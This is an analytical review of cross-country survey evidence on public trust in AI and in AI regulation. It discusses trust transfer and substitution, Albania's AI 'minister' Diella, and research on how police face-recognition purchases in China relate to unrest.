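These surveys are hard to reconcile with the amplification claim, that low trust makes the misuse of AI more dangerous. If the claim is right, Finland would be one of the most exposed countries, and China, Saudi Arabia and the UAE would be among the safest. Yet Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political rights and civil liberties, classes China, Saudi Arabia and the UAE as "not free". Voters, courts and newspapers in those three countries cannot reliably stop or punish their rulers.

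The table compares survey answers from Gillespie and colleagues with the 2024 Corruption Perceptions Index from the campaign group Transparency International. The index runs from 0 (highly corrupt) to 100 (very clean). The middle column shows the average agreement with four statements, including one that current law helps make AI use safe.

| Country | Willing to trust AI | Call AI rules and safeguards adequate | Corruption Perceptions Index, 2024 |
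|---|---:|---:|---:|
| China | 68% | 69% | 43 |
| Saudi Arabia | 62% | 68% | 59 |
| UAE | 65% | 68% | 68 |
| United States | 41% | 29% | 65 |
| New Zealand | 34% | 23% | 83 |
| Finland | 25% | 23% | 88 |

The countries in this table are extreme cases. Among them, those with the cleanest governments are the least satisfied with their AI rules, but other countries don't fit this pattern. Singapore scores 84 on the corruption index and Norway 81, and about half of respondents in each called their AI rules adequate (52% and 51%). Greece scores only 49, and 35% of respondents there called them adequate. People's answers about AI rules are therefore probably a poor guide to how trustworthy their institutions are, and they aren't evidence that good government makes people distrust AI.

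The corruption index also has a weakness here, because it doesn't measure whether anyone can stop rulers from misusing AI. It is based on the views of experts and businesspeople about bribery and similar abuses in the public sector, and the UAE scores slightly better on it than the United States. A government can be fairly free of bribery even if nobody can hold it to account.

Some of the confidence may be justified. China has had binding rules for public generative AI services since August 2023, and 49% of Chinese respondents knew of some law or policy on AI, the highest share in the study. Across all 47 countries, 83% knew of none. A Chinese respondent who was thinking of fraudsters and unreliable chatbots could sincerely call the rules adequate. But those rules mainly bind companies and offer little protection against the police.

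The evidence for the puzzle in these three countries comes from a single online survey. Pew did not poll in any of them, and Stanford HAI's Ipsos figures on trust in government regulation cover none of them.

### Finland and New Zealand

Confidence in AI rules can be low even where trust in government is relatively high. In Finland and New Zealand, trust in the national government was above the OECD average in the OECD's 2021 and 2023 surveys, yet only 23% of people in each country called AI rules adequate.

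Gillespie and colleagues' data suggest that low satisfaction with the rules in Finland and New Zealand doesn't reflect distrust of the state as a whole. Neither country is among the 13 where half or more had low confidence in the government to develop and use AI in the public interest. Most Finns and New Zealanders therefore had at least moderate confidence in their government, although fewer than a quarter were satisfied with the rules.

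In Finland, 86% also said that AI regulation was needed, the highest share of any country, as did 81% in New Zealand. People who expect the state to protect them may be harder to satisfy when it hasn't yet acted. The European Union's AI Act, which covers Finland, became law in August 2024, but its first obligations did not apply until February 2025, after the survey had ended. Finns who said in December 2024 that the safeguards were insufficient may have known this, but that can't be the full explanation, because most people in both countries knew of no AI laws.

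Doubts about the technology and its makers also contribute. About half of Finns thought that AI systems provide a helpful service, but only a third thought they were safe and secure to use. New Zealanders had less confidence in large technology companies than people in any other country surveyed. Trusting the government is consistent with distrusting these companies and thinking that the rules they face are too weak.

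The Nordic countries are similar in wealth and institutional quality, but the share of people calling AI rules adequate was 51% in Norway, 36% in Denmark, 26% in Sweden and 23% in Finland. Their scores on the corruption index are all between 80 and 90, so differences in corruption can't account for the 28-point gap. Gillespie and colleagues suggest that Norwegians trust AI more because they have had more training in it and see more of it at work, and because more of them know about the relevant laws (32%, compared with under 17% in Finland). This explanation was devised after the fact for one country, but it is plausible.

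The same distinction appears when we compare the Melbourne study with Pew's. In Germany, 70% trusted their country to regulate AI effectively in Pew's survey, but only 33% considered the current rules adequate in the Melbourne study. In Canada, the figures were 64% and 27%. In Greece, fewer people trusted their country to regulate AI (22%) than considered the rules adequate (35%). Pew's question is about what a country is capable of, while the Melbourne question is about what it has done so far. A study of whether low trust makes AI misuse more dangerous could therefore rank the same country high or low in trust, depending on whether it measured general trust in institutions, confidence in them as regulators of AI, or satisfaction with current rules.

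### Who answers the surveys

In poorer countries, online surveys mostly reach educated people with internet access. Gillespie and colleagues acknowledge that their samples in emerging economies contain too many graduates, and that their respondents in China, Egypt and Nigeria were more urban than the population. University graduates made up 87% of the sample in India, 78% in Nigeria and 76% in China, compared with 35% in Finland. In the UAE, 68% of respondents were men and only 1% were aged 65 or over.

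In Pew's in-person interviews in India, Poushter and colleagues found that 14% of adults had heard a lot about AI and another 32% had heard a little. In the Melbourne study, which reached a different population, 64% of Indian respondents said they had received training or education in AI. Both results could be accurate for the people who answered, but only Pew's comes close to describing Indian adults as a whole.

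Gillespie and colleagues found that the differences between countries remained after adjusting for age and education. This adjustment only partly corrects for unrepresentative samples. About 13% of the Indian respondents, roughly 130 people, had no degree, and because they had all joined an online survey panel, they can't represent villagers who rarely use the internet. The adjustment also didn't account for whether respondents lived in a city.

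Other pollsters face the same difficulty. For a recent survey with Google, Ipsos (2026) drew its American sample from KnowledgePanel, a standing panel that it recruits by randomly sampling addresses. In other countries it used online panels and "river" sampling, which recruits people as they browse the web. Differences between the United States and Nigeria in that survey may therefore partly reflect how Ipsos found its respondents.

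One part of the pattern, the greater faith of emerging economies in their governments as regulators, seems to disappear with better sampling. Pew interviewed people by telephone or face to face in most of its 25 countries. If we sort those countries by the International Monetary Fund's classification, the median share of people who trusted their own country to regulate AI was 54% in the emerging economies and 55% in the advanced ones. However, Pew's question and list of countries differ from Melbourne's.

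Online samples may exaggerate trust in government in Latin America, where 61% of Argentines trusted their government in the Ipsos poll but only 33% trusted their country in Pew's. In India the difference ran the other way, with 65% in the Ipsos poll and 89% in Pew's. Only 46% of Indian adults had heard even a little about AI, so at least 43% (89 − 46) trusted their country to regulate something they did not report having heard of. They must have been expressing a general attitude to India or its government. Poushter and colleagues also found that supporters of the governing party were more trusting than other people in most of the countries they polled.

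### Optimism and exposure

People in emerging economies may trust AI because they expect more from it. Gillespie and colleagues found that 90% of them expected benefits, compared with 79% in advanced economies, and 82% had seen or experienced benefits, compared with 65%. The researchers suggest that AI can fill gaps in services, such as a shortage of doctors, that are less severe in rich countries. People who expected benefits were also more willing to trust AI, with correlations between 0.42 and 0.57, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

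The 2026 Google survey, reported by Stanford HAI, shows a similar contrast in attitudes to AI. More than a fifth of respondents in Nigeria, India and the UAE were "extremely excited" about using AI for companionship, while 36% of Americans were "not excited at all". More than 60% of respondents in Nigeria, India, Mexico and the UAE expected AI to create more jobs than it destroys, but 67% of Americans expected the opposite.

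Still, hope about the economy can't be the whole explanation. More than 60% of people in Japan and South Korea also expected more jobs, yet only 28% of Japanese were willing to trust AI in the Melbourne study. Many people in emerging economies evidently trust AI while fearing for their work. Job loss was the main worry about AI, or tied for first, in China, Egypt, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and South Africa, and people in emerging economies were more likely than others to say they had seen AI destroy jobs (46% to 34%).

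Optimism about AI could still make people more trusting of regulators. In 19 of the countries Pew surveyed, people who were more excited than concerned about AI were more likely to trust their country to regulate it. The gap was widest in Greece, where 51% of the excited and 16% of the concerned trusted their country. But trust in regulators could also make people more excited about AI, since someone who thinks the rules are sound has less reason to worry.

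Exposure to AI explains less of the difference in trust between countries than the Melbourne study suggests. In that study, 80% of people in emerging economies used AI regularly, compared with 58% in advanced economies, and people who used it more also trusted it more. But these figures come from the same well-connected samples. Stanford HAI points out that AI adoption rises with income per head when whole populations are measured. Pew likewise found a correlation of 0.81 between a country's income per head and the share of adults who had heard a lot about AI. If exposure produced trust, the Japanese, 53% of whom had heard a lot about AI, would trust it more than people in most other countries do, but they don't.

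Changes over time also count against the idea that using AI makes people trust it more. In 17 countries that Gillespie and colleagues surveyed in both 2022 and 2024, the share of employees who said their organisation used AI rose from 34% to 71%. Over the same period, willingness to rely on AI systems fell from 52% to 43%, and in Japan from 43% to 21%. People who already trust AI probably use it more, which would explain why use and trust are correlated within a country even though trust hasn't risen overall as use has spread.

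### Habits in answering

People with the same opinion may choose different points on a survey scale, and how they choose can vary by country. Respondents in some countries tend to agree with whatever statement they are given, while those in others prefer the middle of the scale. All four Melbourne statements about AI rules were favourable, so a tendency to agree would have raised the score.

There is some sign of this in Saudi Arabia, Egypt and the UAE, where majorities agreed that regulation of AI was needed, that existing safeguards were adequate, and that there was already too much regulation. A respondent could consistently hold all three views, but they are hard to reconcile.

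The habit of agreeing does not work as a general explanation, however, because people with that habit should also agree more often that regulation is needed. India and the UAE had the lowest agreement of all 47 countries on that question, at 48% and 57%. People in emerging economies also did not choose higher points on every scale. They were about as concerned about the risks of AI as people in advanced economies (78% and 79%), and people in China were the least concerned, at 67%.

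Comparisons between countries can also mislead when people judge by different standards. King, Murray and colleagues (2004), in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, asked people in China and Mexico how much say they had in what their government did. Chinese respondents rated their own influence higher, although only Mexico had competitive elections. Respondents also rated short descriptions of imaginary people with more or less influence, which showed what each respondent meant by the points on the scale. Adjusting for these differences reversed the order, and more than 40% of the Chinese respondents placed themselves below the imaginary person with the least influence.

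The same could be true of "adequate" AI rules. A person who has never seen a court overrule the government may consider weak protection adequate, while a Finn may expect far more. The Melbourne study didn't include such descriptions for comparison, so we can't tell how much of the 46-point gap between China and Finland comes from different standards. Of the explanations based on how people answer, this one seems the most likely to matter in Finland and New Zealand, where people aren't afraid to criticise the rules.

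### Fear of speaking freely

In an authoritarian state, people may praise the government to pollsters because criticism could be dangerous. Researchers try to get round this with a list experiment. They randomly divide respondents into two groups, show each group a list of statements, and ask only how many they agree with, so nobody reveals which ones. The first group sees, say, three harmless statements. The second sees the same three plus a sensitive one, such as "I support the government". If the first group agrees with 1.8 statements on average and the second with 2.4, the difference of 0.6 implies that 60% support the government.

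In China, list experiments have found much less support for the regime than direct questions do. Robinson and Tannenberg (2019), in *Self-censorship of regime support in authoritarian states*, ran four in an online survey, and support was about 25 percentage points lower in each. Carter, Carter and Schick (2024), in *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?*, found that over 90% of people supported the Communist Party when asked directly, but only 50% to 70% did in list experiments. They consider even that an upper limit, since some people may not believe that the list hides their answers.

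Evidence from Russia suggests caution about list experiments. In *Is Putin's popularity real?* (2017), Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues used them to estimate that about 80% of Russians supported Vladimir Putin in early 2015, within 10 points of the result from direct questions. When they repeated the exercise some years later, the lists gave clearly lower support than direct questions did. But they also found signs that a longer list can itself lower the count, perhaps because people answer it less carefully. If so, part of the gap in any such study is not due to fear.

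List experiments are also imprecise. With 1,000 respondents split into two groups, and answers that typically vary by about 0.9 statements, the margin of error is around 11 points, compared with about 3 points for a direct question to the same 1,000 people. A researcher would need several thousand respondents in each country to measure fear reasonably well.

None of these studies asked about AI, and saying that AI rules are inadequate is probably safer in China than saying that one opposes the Party, so a correction of 25 points is likely to be too large for the Melbourne figures. Subtracting 25 points from the 69% of Chinese respondents who called AI rules adequate would still leave 44%, about the same as the 47-country average of 43% and well above the United States and Finland.

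India and Nigeria provide a better test of whether fear is needed to explain such high figures. Both have competitive elections and a press that criticises the government, though neither is free of intimidation. The share calling AI rules adequate was 73% in India and 70% in Nigeria, slightly higher than in China (69%), Saudi Arabia (68%), the UAE (68%) and Egypt (67%). If fear had added 20 or more points in the authoritarian countries, their figures should be higher than those of India and Nigeria, unless something else lowered them. The simplest explanation is that unrepresentative samples and enthusiasm for AI raised the figures in all six countries, while fear added an unknown amount in some of them.

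## How trust in institutions shapes whether people accept and rely on AI

A patient who trusts a hospital may also trust the software it uses to read scans. Researchers call this trust transfer, in which confidence in an institution extends to the AI it runs or vouches for. Distrust can lead to substitution, in which people turn to a machine because they distrust the person who would otherwise decide. For example, someone who thinks planning officials take bribes may want a computer to decide on building permits.

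In a low-trust country, transfer would make people warier of AI, while substitution would make them more eager to use it for decisions that officials now make. There is evidence for both.

### The Melbourne model

The largest study that seems to support transfer is the Melbourne survey of 47 countries. Gillespie and colleagues fitted a structural equation model, a statistical technique that estimates several linked relationships at once, to its answers. In their model, four sets of beliefs predict how much people trust AI systems, and that trust predicts whether people accept AI, meaning that they approve of its use in society. The beliefs can also affect acceptance directly.

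The table shows the strength of each link. The last column gives each factor's total effect on acceptance, which is its effect on trust multiplied by 0.43 (the effect of trust on acceptance), plus its direct effect.

| Beliefs | Effect on trust | Direct effect on acceptance | Combined effect on acceptance |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Institutional: AI laws are adequate, and organisations will use AI in the public interest | 0.62 | 0.17 | 0.44 |
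| Expected benefits of AI | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| Knowledge of AI, including training | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Perceived risks of AI | −0.08 | −0.05 | −0.08 |

We compare these numbers in standard deviations, which measure how widely people's answers spread around the average. Suppose two people expect the same benefits from AI, know the same amount about it and worry equally about its risks, but one scores a standard deviation higher on the institutional beliefs. The model predicts that this person's trust in AI will be 0.62 standard deviations higher.

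Institutional beliefs predict trust 2.7 times as strongly as expected benefits do, but they predict acceptance only 1.4 times as strongly. People who expect AI to be useful tend to approve of it even when they don't trust it much. So distrust of institutions may hold back the use of AI less than the 0.62 figure suggests.

That figure is also weaker evidence for transfer than it looks, because the "institutional" questions are all about AI, not about trust in the courts or the police in general. Someone who thinks AI is safe will probably also say that the rules are good enough and that companies can be trusted with it, so people's opinion of AI could be shaping their answers about institutions.

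The four sets of beliefs together account for 79% of the variation in trust. That is a very high share for a survey of attitudes, probably partly because the questions overlap. Everyone also answered all the questions in one sitting, so a general enthusiasm for AI could have raised every score. If such enthusiasm correlated at 0.8 with both the institutional answers and trust in AI, those two would correlate at 0.64 (0.8 × 0.8) even if neither affected the other.

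Income might also explain part of the link. Among people with high incomes, 69% thought existing AI rules were sufficient, compared with 28% of those with low incomes, and high earners were about twice as likely to trust AI. They may have had better experiences with the technology. The published diagram of the model includes education and living in an emerging economy as predictors, but not income.

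Changes over time offer a rough check on the model. In the 17 countries surveyed in both 2022 and 2024, willingness to rely on AI fell while the average rating of AI laws and safeguards stayed the same, so something other than opinions of the rules must have lowered trust. It could have been falling confidence in the organisations that use AI, which would fit the model. But worry about the risks of AI also rose in those years, and risks have very little weight in the model. Because the model describes how people differ at one moment, it may not explain well why they change their minds.

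### DeepSeek and ChatGPT in China

A better test would compare two AI systems, only one of them backed by the institution in question. Huang, Jia and Pan (2026) did roughly this in *Institutional Trust and the Domestic AI Advantage*, using DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, and ChatGPT, an American one that people in mainland China can reach only by getting round restrictions. Between February and April 2025 they surveyed 405 adults in mainland China who had recently used both Chinese and foreign AI products.

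Respondents rated each chatbot from 1 to 5 on two kinds of trust. Cognitive trust is the judgment that a system is competent and reliable. Affective trust is more emotional, and the researchers measured it partly by asking whether people would share their state of mind with the chatbot and expected it to support them. The researchers also measured institutional trust, with statements such as "Government officials responsible for AI governance are trustworthy."

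On average, DeepSeek was rated slightly higher on cognitive trust (3.58 to 3.50) and higher by a wider margin on affective trust (3.44 to 3.18). The table shows how these ratings varied with institutional trust, where "low" and "high" mean one standard deviation below and above the average.

| Rating | Low institutional trust | High institutional trust | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek, cognitive trust | 3.36 | 3.81 | 0.45 |
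| ChatGPT, cognitive trust | 3.38 | 3.62 | 0.24 |
| DeepSeek, affective trust | 3.20 | 3.68 | 0.48 |
| ChatGPT, affective trust | 3.11 | 3.25 | 0.14 |

People with more faith in the Chinese government's handling of AI also rated ChatGPT higher. Their trust in the government is unlikely to have carried over to ChatGPT, since the government restricts it. More likely, some respondents like AI in general or tend to rate everything highly. The same tendencies could explain about half of the rise in cognitive trust in DeepSeek (0.24 of 0.45).

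Subtracting ChatGPT's rise from DeepSeek's leaves 0.21 points of cognitive trust and 0.34 points of affective trust. These differences are better estimates of transfer because each person rated both chatbots, so a habit of giving high ratings would largely cancel out. They are modest on a scale from 1 to 5, and they suggest that transfer has more to do with feeling that a system is on one's side than with thinking it works well.

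Huang and colleagues found that people with little institutional trust rated ChatGPT and DeepSeek almost equally for competence and rated DeepSeek slightly higher on affective trust. They had expected these respondents to be drawn to ChatGPT because it seemed independent of the Chinese state. Distrust removed most of DeepSeek's advantage as the domestic product, but it didn't give ChatGPT a clear lead.

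The sample leaves out the people in whom both effects might be strongest. People who distrust the government so much that they refuse to use Chinese AI weren't eligible, and neither were loyal citizens who use nothing else. The respondents were also disproportionately young students. Since the survey recorded everything at one time, a good experience with DeepSeek could have improved people's opinion of the government's AI policy.

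### Survey experiments on police use of AI

Experiments can avoid the problem of not knowing which opinion came first. Researchers randomly assign people to read about different institutions using AI, so any difference between the groups' answers must come from what they read.

In *Institutional factors driving citizen perceptions of AI in government*, Schiff, Schiff and colleagues (2023) gave 4,200 Americans descriptions of police AI that varied in three ways. The user was either a local sheriff or the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), the software either predicted crime among the public or reviewed cases to detect misconduct by officers, and the agency either had or lacked the money and expertise to run it.

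Respondents clearly preferred the local sheriff to the FBI as a user of AI. This fits the idea that trust in an institution transfers to its use of AI, since Americans usually trust local government more than federal government. But the preference could also reflect differences in the powers of a sheriff and the FBI and in the cases they handle. Whether the software was used to monitor the public or the police mattered less, and reactions to that difference divided along political lines.

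In the third comparison, telling people that an agency had or lacked the means to run the system made no detectable difference to their trust or support. This is worrying, because an agency without the expertise to use predictive software ought to lose public support. If the result is typical, people's trust in police AI depends on who the police are and very little on whether they can use it properly.

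In *Algorithms in the public sector*, Wenzelburger, König and colleagues (2024) reached a similar conclusion after asking 2,661 people in Germany about software for predictive policing and skin cancer detection. Whether respondents accepted the software depended much more on their trust in the organisation using it and on how much the problem mattered to them than on how well the software performed. But the researchers couldn't assign how much each respondent trusted the police, so their result has some of the same weakness as the Melbourne model.

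### Preferring a machine to a distrusted official

Transfer and substitution can both be true, because transfer is about how much people trust a machine, while substitution is about whether they trust it more than the official it would replace.

Suppose a person's trust in a machine equals *a* + *bT*, where *T* is the person's trust in officials, *a* is the trust that someone with no trust in officials would place in the machine, and *b* is the share of any change in *T* that carries over to trust in the machine. The person prefers the machine when *a* + *bT* is greater than *T*. If *b* is less than 1, this happens whenever *T* is below *a* / (1 − *b*).

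As a hypothetical example, suppose trust is measured from 0 to 10, *a* is 3 and *b* is 0.5, so the threshold is 6. Someone who trusts officials at 8 trusts the machine at 7 and would rather deal with an official. Someone who trusts officials at 2 trusts the machine at only 4 but still prefers it to an official. The second person therefore trusts AI less but is more willing to let it take over from officials.

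If a survey's only question is "do you trust AI?", it will therefore detect transfer and miss substitution. The size of *b* matters, and we can roughly estimate it from the Chinese data. People with low institutional trust scored about 1.5 points lower than those with high institutional trust on trust in the government's handling of AI, but just under 0.5 points lower on trust in DeepSeek, so *b* was around 0.3. The two scales used different questions, and errors in measuring trust tend to make *b* look smaller than it is, so this shows only that substitution is possible.

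Several experiments have found that distrust of human decision-makers can make people more willing to accept algorithms. *Perceived corruption reduces algorithm aversion* (Castelo, 2024) reports that people's usual reluctance to let an algorithm decide weakens when they see the human alternative as corrupt. Perceived bias can have a similar effect. *Threat of racial and economic inequality increases preference for algorithm decision-making* (Bigman, Yam and colleagues, 2021) describes four studies, with 2,819 participants in the United States and Singapore, about deciding which COVID-19 patients to treat first. Participants became more favourable to an algorithm after the researchers drew attention to racial and economic inequality in medical outcomes.

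Miller and Keiser (2021) looked at traffic enforcement in the United States in *Representative Bureaucracy and Attitudes Toward Automated Decision Making*. Black respondents were more favourable to automated enforcement, compared with enforcement by police officers, when the police force lacked Black officers. This is a sensible response, since a red-light camera can't see a driver's race in the way that an officer at the roadside can. (A city can still choose which neighbourhoods get the cameras.)

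Other results show limits to people's willingness to replace institutions with AI. Starke and Lünich (2020), in *Artificial intelligence for political decision-making in the European Union*, asked 572 people to judge decisions by EU politicians, by an AI system, or by both together. Respondents tended to see decisions by AI alone as illegitimate, although critics have long called EU decisions remote and undemocratic, which might have made people more open to AI. They rated the process and results of joint decisions no differently from those of decisions by politicians alone.

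The type of decision may explain the difference. Whether a car ran a red light is a narrow question with a right answer, so an official's discretion mostly adds opportunities for bias. Setting a budget involves choosing between people's interests, and voters may want that choice made by someone they can remove from office. If so, distrust should make people keenest to automate decisions about permits, fines, benefits and public contracts.

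These studies also tend to simplify the choice people face. Participants compare "a human" with "an algorithm", as if the two were independent. In practice, the officials whom people distrust often choose the software, pay for it and decide what it should look for.

### Diella, Albania's AI "minister"

On 11 September 2025, Albanian Prime Minister Edi Rama presented a new cabinet that included an AI avatar called Diella. The Journal's *Albania appoints 'corruption-free' AI-generated 'minister' to oversee public tenders* reported that Diella would make all decisions on tenders, in which firms bid for government contracts.

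Albanians had reason to want a change. Tirana Times reported at the time that several former ministers were in prison or on trial and that the mayor of Tirana, an ally of Rama, was in jail on corruption charges.

Before its promotion to minister, Diella was already in use as a chatbot on e-Albania, the government's website for public services. The promotion changed little legally. A decree made Rama responsible for the "establishment and functioning" of the virtual ministry, according to AlgorithmWatch's *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade*, which concluded that Diella was not really part of the government. Diella was supposed to be incorruptible and to clean up the government, but it answered to Rama, who led that government.

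Five months later, Diella was still technically a chatbot, and *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* (Shehu, 2026) quotes an IT expert, Besmir Semanaj, who saw no public evidence that it had become an autonomous decision-maker. By then the actor Anila Bisha was suing the government for €1 million over the avatar's use of her face and voice. She says she agreed to their use for the website's assistant for one year, and nobody told her about the ministerial role. The government says her claim has no basis. In the same month, the project won an award for government innovation in Dubai.

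The agency that built Diella, the National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI), runs the Albanian state's computer systems and buys technology for them. In December 2025 a special anti-corruption court ordered measures, including house arrest, against senior AKSHI officials. Prosecutors accused eight people of manipulating the agency's tenders, and Politiko's *A criminal group at the head of the AKSHI* reports that the alleged methods included violence and hostage-taking.

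IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reports that, as of August 2026, prosecutors had charged AKSHI's director and deputy director and two owners of technology companies, but had not indicted anyone. The article draws on work by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, a network of investigative journalists. Prosecutors allege that officials steered contracts to a criminal group in return for kickbacks, some in cash hidden in wine boxes. The authorities had ordered the seizure of more than €40 million in assets. Diella's development was not among the suspect tenders. The investigation was still open in mid-September, when ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) marked the avatar's first year.

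Diella has yet to start work on tenders. According to an October 2026 headline in Abc News's *Fondet do gjurmohen nga tenderi te fiskalizimi*, the economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, promised that AI would be used in procurement before the end of autumn. An undated government page, the Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj*, gives her target as the autumn of the following year. The later date looks more realistic, because Rama said in November that the government was only now ready to start building the new procurement system.

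The plan has also become less radical. In his speech in the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, Rama describes a system that would pull a company's details from more than 40 public registers, so that firms no longer have to collect documents before bidding. Diella would also oversee how technical specifications are written, maximum prices are calculated and bids are evaluated. But according to the agency's summary, people will continue to make the decisions, fourteen months after the government promised to hand them all to Diella. Kokonozi (2026), in *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual*, reports that a second virtual assistant, named Gjoni, will join Diella.

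In the same speech, Rama argued that Albanian procurement is already much cleaner than its reputation. He said contracts awarded without competition had fallen from 31% of procedures in 2012 to 2.4% in the past year, and 23% of Albania's contracts attracted only one bid, compared with 32.3% in the EU in 2025. If these figures are right, the improvement came before Diella had any part in procurement, which makes ordinary legal reform look like the better remedy.

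The figures also can't rule out the kind of fraud that prosecutors allege at AKSHI. Officials can choose the winner of a tender in advance even when there are several bidders. IntelliNews reports that, according to prosecutors, a technology entrepreneur was kidnapped and threatened with death to make him drop appeals against more than a dozen AKSHI tenders. Software that compared the bids would not have detected such a crime, because it took place outside the documents.

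Diella therefore shows what a government can promise, but it is weak evidence of whether citizens want substitution. Opposition MPs banged on their desks and shouted when Rama presented his programme, but their reaction doesn't show much about what other Albanians think. Diella also isn't a case of AI misuse so far, because nobody has shown that it helped anyone rig a contract.

### What follows for misuse

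If transfer is the stronger effect, people in low-trust societies should take up AI more slowly, which would give them some protection. Someone who distrusts the health ministry won't tell its chatbot about an illness, so nobody can leak or exploit what they would have said, but they also lose whatever help it could have given. The protection covers only systems people can refuse. A resident can't opt out of the software police use to decide where to patrol, and a company that wants a state contract must use the state's procurement system.

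Substitution carries a different danger, because it could lead people to welcome a system that leaves the same officials in charge. Whoever writes the specifications for a tender can favour a friend's company before any software reads the bids, and an official who can adjust how the software scores the bids has another chance to do so. Officials may also blame the software for their decisions. Lowy Institute's *Albania's AI-generated minister* describes a worry in the region that political avatars could become convenient scapegoats for unpopular decisions.

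Automation could make corruption easier to catch, though. A system that records every change to its scoring rules would leave better evidence than a private conversation. The records would help only if courts, auditors and losing bidders could inspect them and the officials under suspicion could not alter them. Albania's government has said that Diella's decisions will be auditable, but as of August 2026 it had not fully explained how Diella would oversee tenders.

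## How AI can help untrustworthy leaders abuse their power

Leaders who want to spy on opponents, jail critics or stay in office illegally need many people to help them, and those people don't always cooperate. When South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law in December 2024 and sent soldiers to parliament, many of the soldiers hung back. Legislators got into the building and voted against the decree within hours.

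AI might remove this obstacle. The argument has four steps:

1. Leaders who abuse their power need people to watch the public, judge who is a threat and enforce orders.
2. Those people can refuse, leak or resist.
3. AI can do part of their work.
4. Abuse therefore becomes cheaper and harder to stop.

Public trust doesn't appear in any of these steps. The argument is about leaders who don't deserve trust, whether or not they have it.

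### Weak points in the argument

Dependence on other people is a poor safeguard if those people rarely object. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) describes Lavender, an AI system that the Israeli military used to recommend targets in Gaza. The military said that analysts checked each target against international law and its own rules. Investigative reports say that analysts spent only 20 seconds on a target, to confirm that it was a man. If the reports are right, the analysts hardly acted as a check.

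Even rare refusals can matter, because one leak can expose a whole programme. Suppose an illegal surveillance programme needs 1,000 people, and each has a 0.5% chance of exposing it in a given year. The chance that nobody does is 0.995^1000, or about 0.7%. If AI lets the government run the programme with 100 people, that chance rises to 0.995^100, or about 61%. These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that people decide independently, when real colleagues influence one another. But a leader who needs only 100 people can also pick the most loyal ones.

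AI is better at watching and sorting people than at enforcing orders. A camera system can pick a face out of a crowd, but a police officer still has to make the arrest. Surveillance systems also need skilled staff. *Exporting the Tools of Dictatorship* (Carter and Carter) cites research on governments that bought such tools and then struggled to use them. It also cites reports that Ugandan police put spyware on the phone of the opposition leader Bobi Wine, then needed engineers from the Chinese company Huawei to help operate it. Foreign engineers could also refuse to help, though they may have less reason than local officers to care about Ugandan politics.

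The software used to choose whom to punish doesn't need to be advanced either, because a government that doesn't mind detaining innocent people can tolerate many errors. In China's Xinjiang region, the police platform that monitors Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority, uses sophisticated image recognition to collect data, but Sania and colleagues report that simple rules determine whom the police detain.

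Whether AI makes abuse harder to stop, as well as easier, depends on what happens outside the government. A leak achieves little if no court, newspaper or electorate acts on it. Where these checks work, they may still catch an abuse that involved very few people, especially since computer systems can leave records for investigators to seize.

### Face recognition and unrest in China

Chinese police buy more face-recognition software after local unrest, and the software seems to help them prevent further unrest. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) collected 28,023 contracts between public security agencies and face-recognition companies. In one, a city police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that would cover at least 30 million people. They compared the timing of local contracts with that of 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 from GDELT,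 a database that extracts events from news reports.

When unrest in a prefecture (an administrative area below the province) rose by one standard deviation, or about 18 events in a quarter, police purchases of AI rose by 0.20 standard deviations in the next quarter. That is roughly 0.7 of a contract, compared with an average of 1.7. The average prefecture had only 2.4 events in a quarter, but the standard deviation is large because unrest is concentrated in a few places. Purchases rose only slightly before the unrest, which suggests that the police were reacting to it.

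Fast-growing cities might have both more protests and more money for software. To rule out this explanation, Beraja and colleagues used the weather. When there is unrest elsewhere in China, conditions such as thunder and rain affect whether it also breaks out in a particular prefecture. Unrest predicted this way should have little to do with local economic growth, yet it also led to more software purchases. The estimated effect was larger, at 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

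They then found that the same weather led to less unrest where the police already had more AI. A one-standard-deviation increase in the stock of police AI cut the weather's effect by about a quarter, and a larger combined stock of AI and high-resolution cameras cut it by more than half. Cameras without the software made no detectable difference. Neither did AI bought by hospitals, schools and other bodies outside public security, so the result isn't just a sign that modern, well-run local governments have fewer protests.

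The estimate of a quarter is imprecise, since the margin of error runs from almost no reduction to about a half. Although the weather was effectively random, the AI purchases weren't, so police forces that invested in AI may also have become better at other kinds of repression. The data cover only reported unrest, which would also fall if officials became better at keeping protests out of the news. The patterns were similar for protests, demands and threats, which probably attract different amounts of censorship, so censorship is a less likely explanation but still a possible one.

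The study also has some direct evidence on whether AI replaces people. In the year after buying it, police departments hired fewer officers, and more of their new hires worked at desks instead of on patrol. This only partly fits the third step of the argument, because the departments still needed people to interpret the software's output. Beraja and colleagues claim that AI supplies some of the state's power to coerce, but they don't think that China's political stability rests mainly on it.

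### Who buys surveillance systems

Repression at home has helped Chinese companies sell abroad. *AI-tocracy* found that firms that won a police contract in a prefecture with recent unrest produced about ten more software products over the next two years, an increase of 49%, and became three times as likely to start exporting.

Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025), in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, used company announcements and news reports to trace where such exports go. They found 1,636 international deals between 2008 and 2021. China had the most export deals (250), followed by the United States (215).

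The study concludes that autocracies and weak democracies are "more likely to import surveillance AI", but this is relative to other advanced technology, such as robotics. Among the 100 largest economies, mature democracies made an average of 18.2 import deals, while the other countries made 8.5. After adjusting for national income and distance, a given exporter was 3.8 percentage points less likely to sell other advanced technology to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a mature democracy. For surveillance AI, the gap was only 0.5 points (−3.8 + 3.3 = −0.5), so mature democracies buy these systems about as readily as the other countries do.

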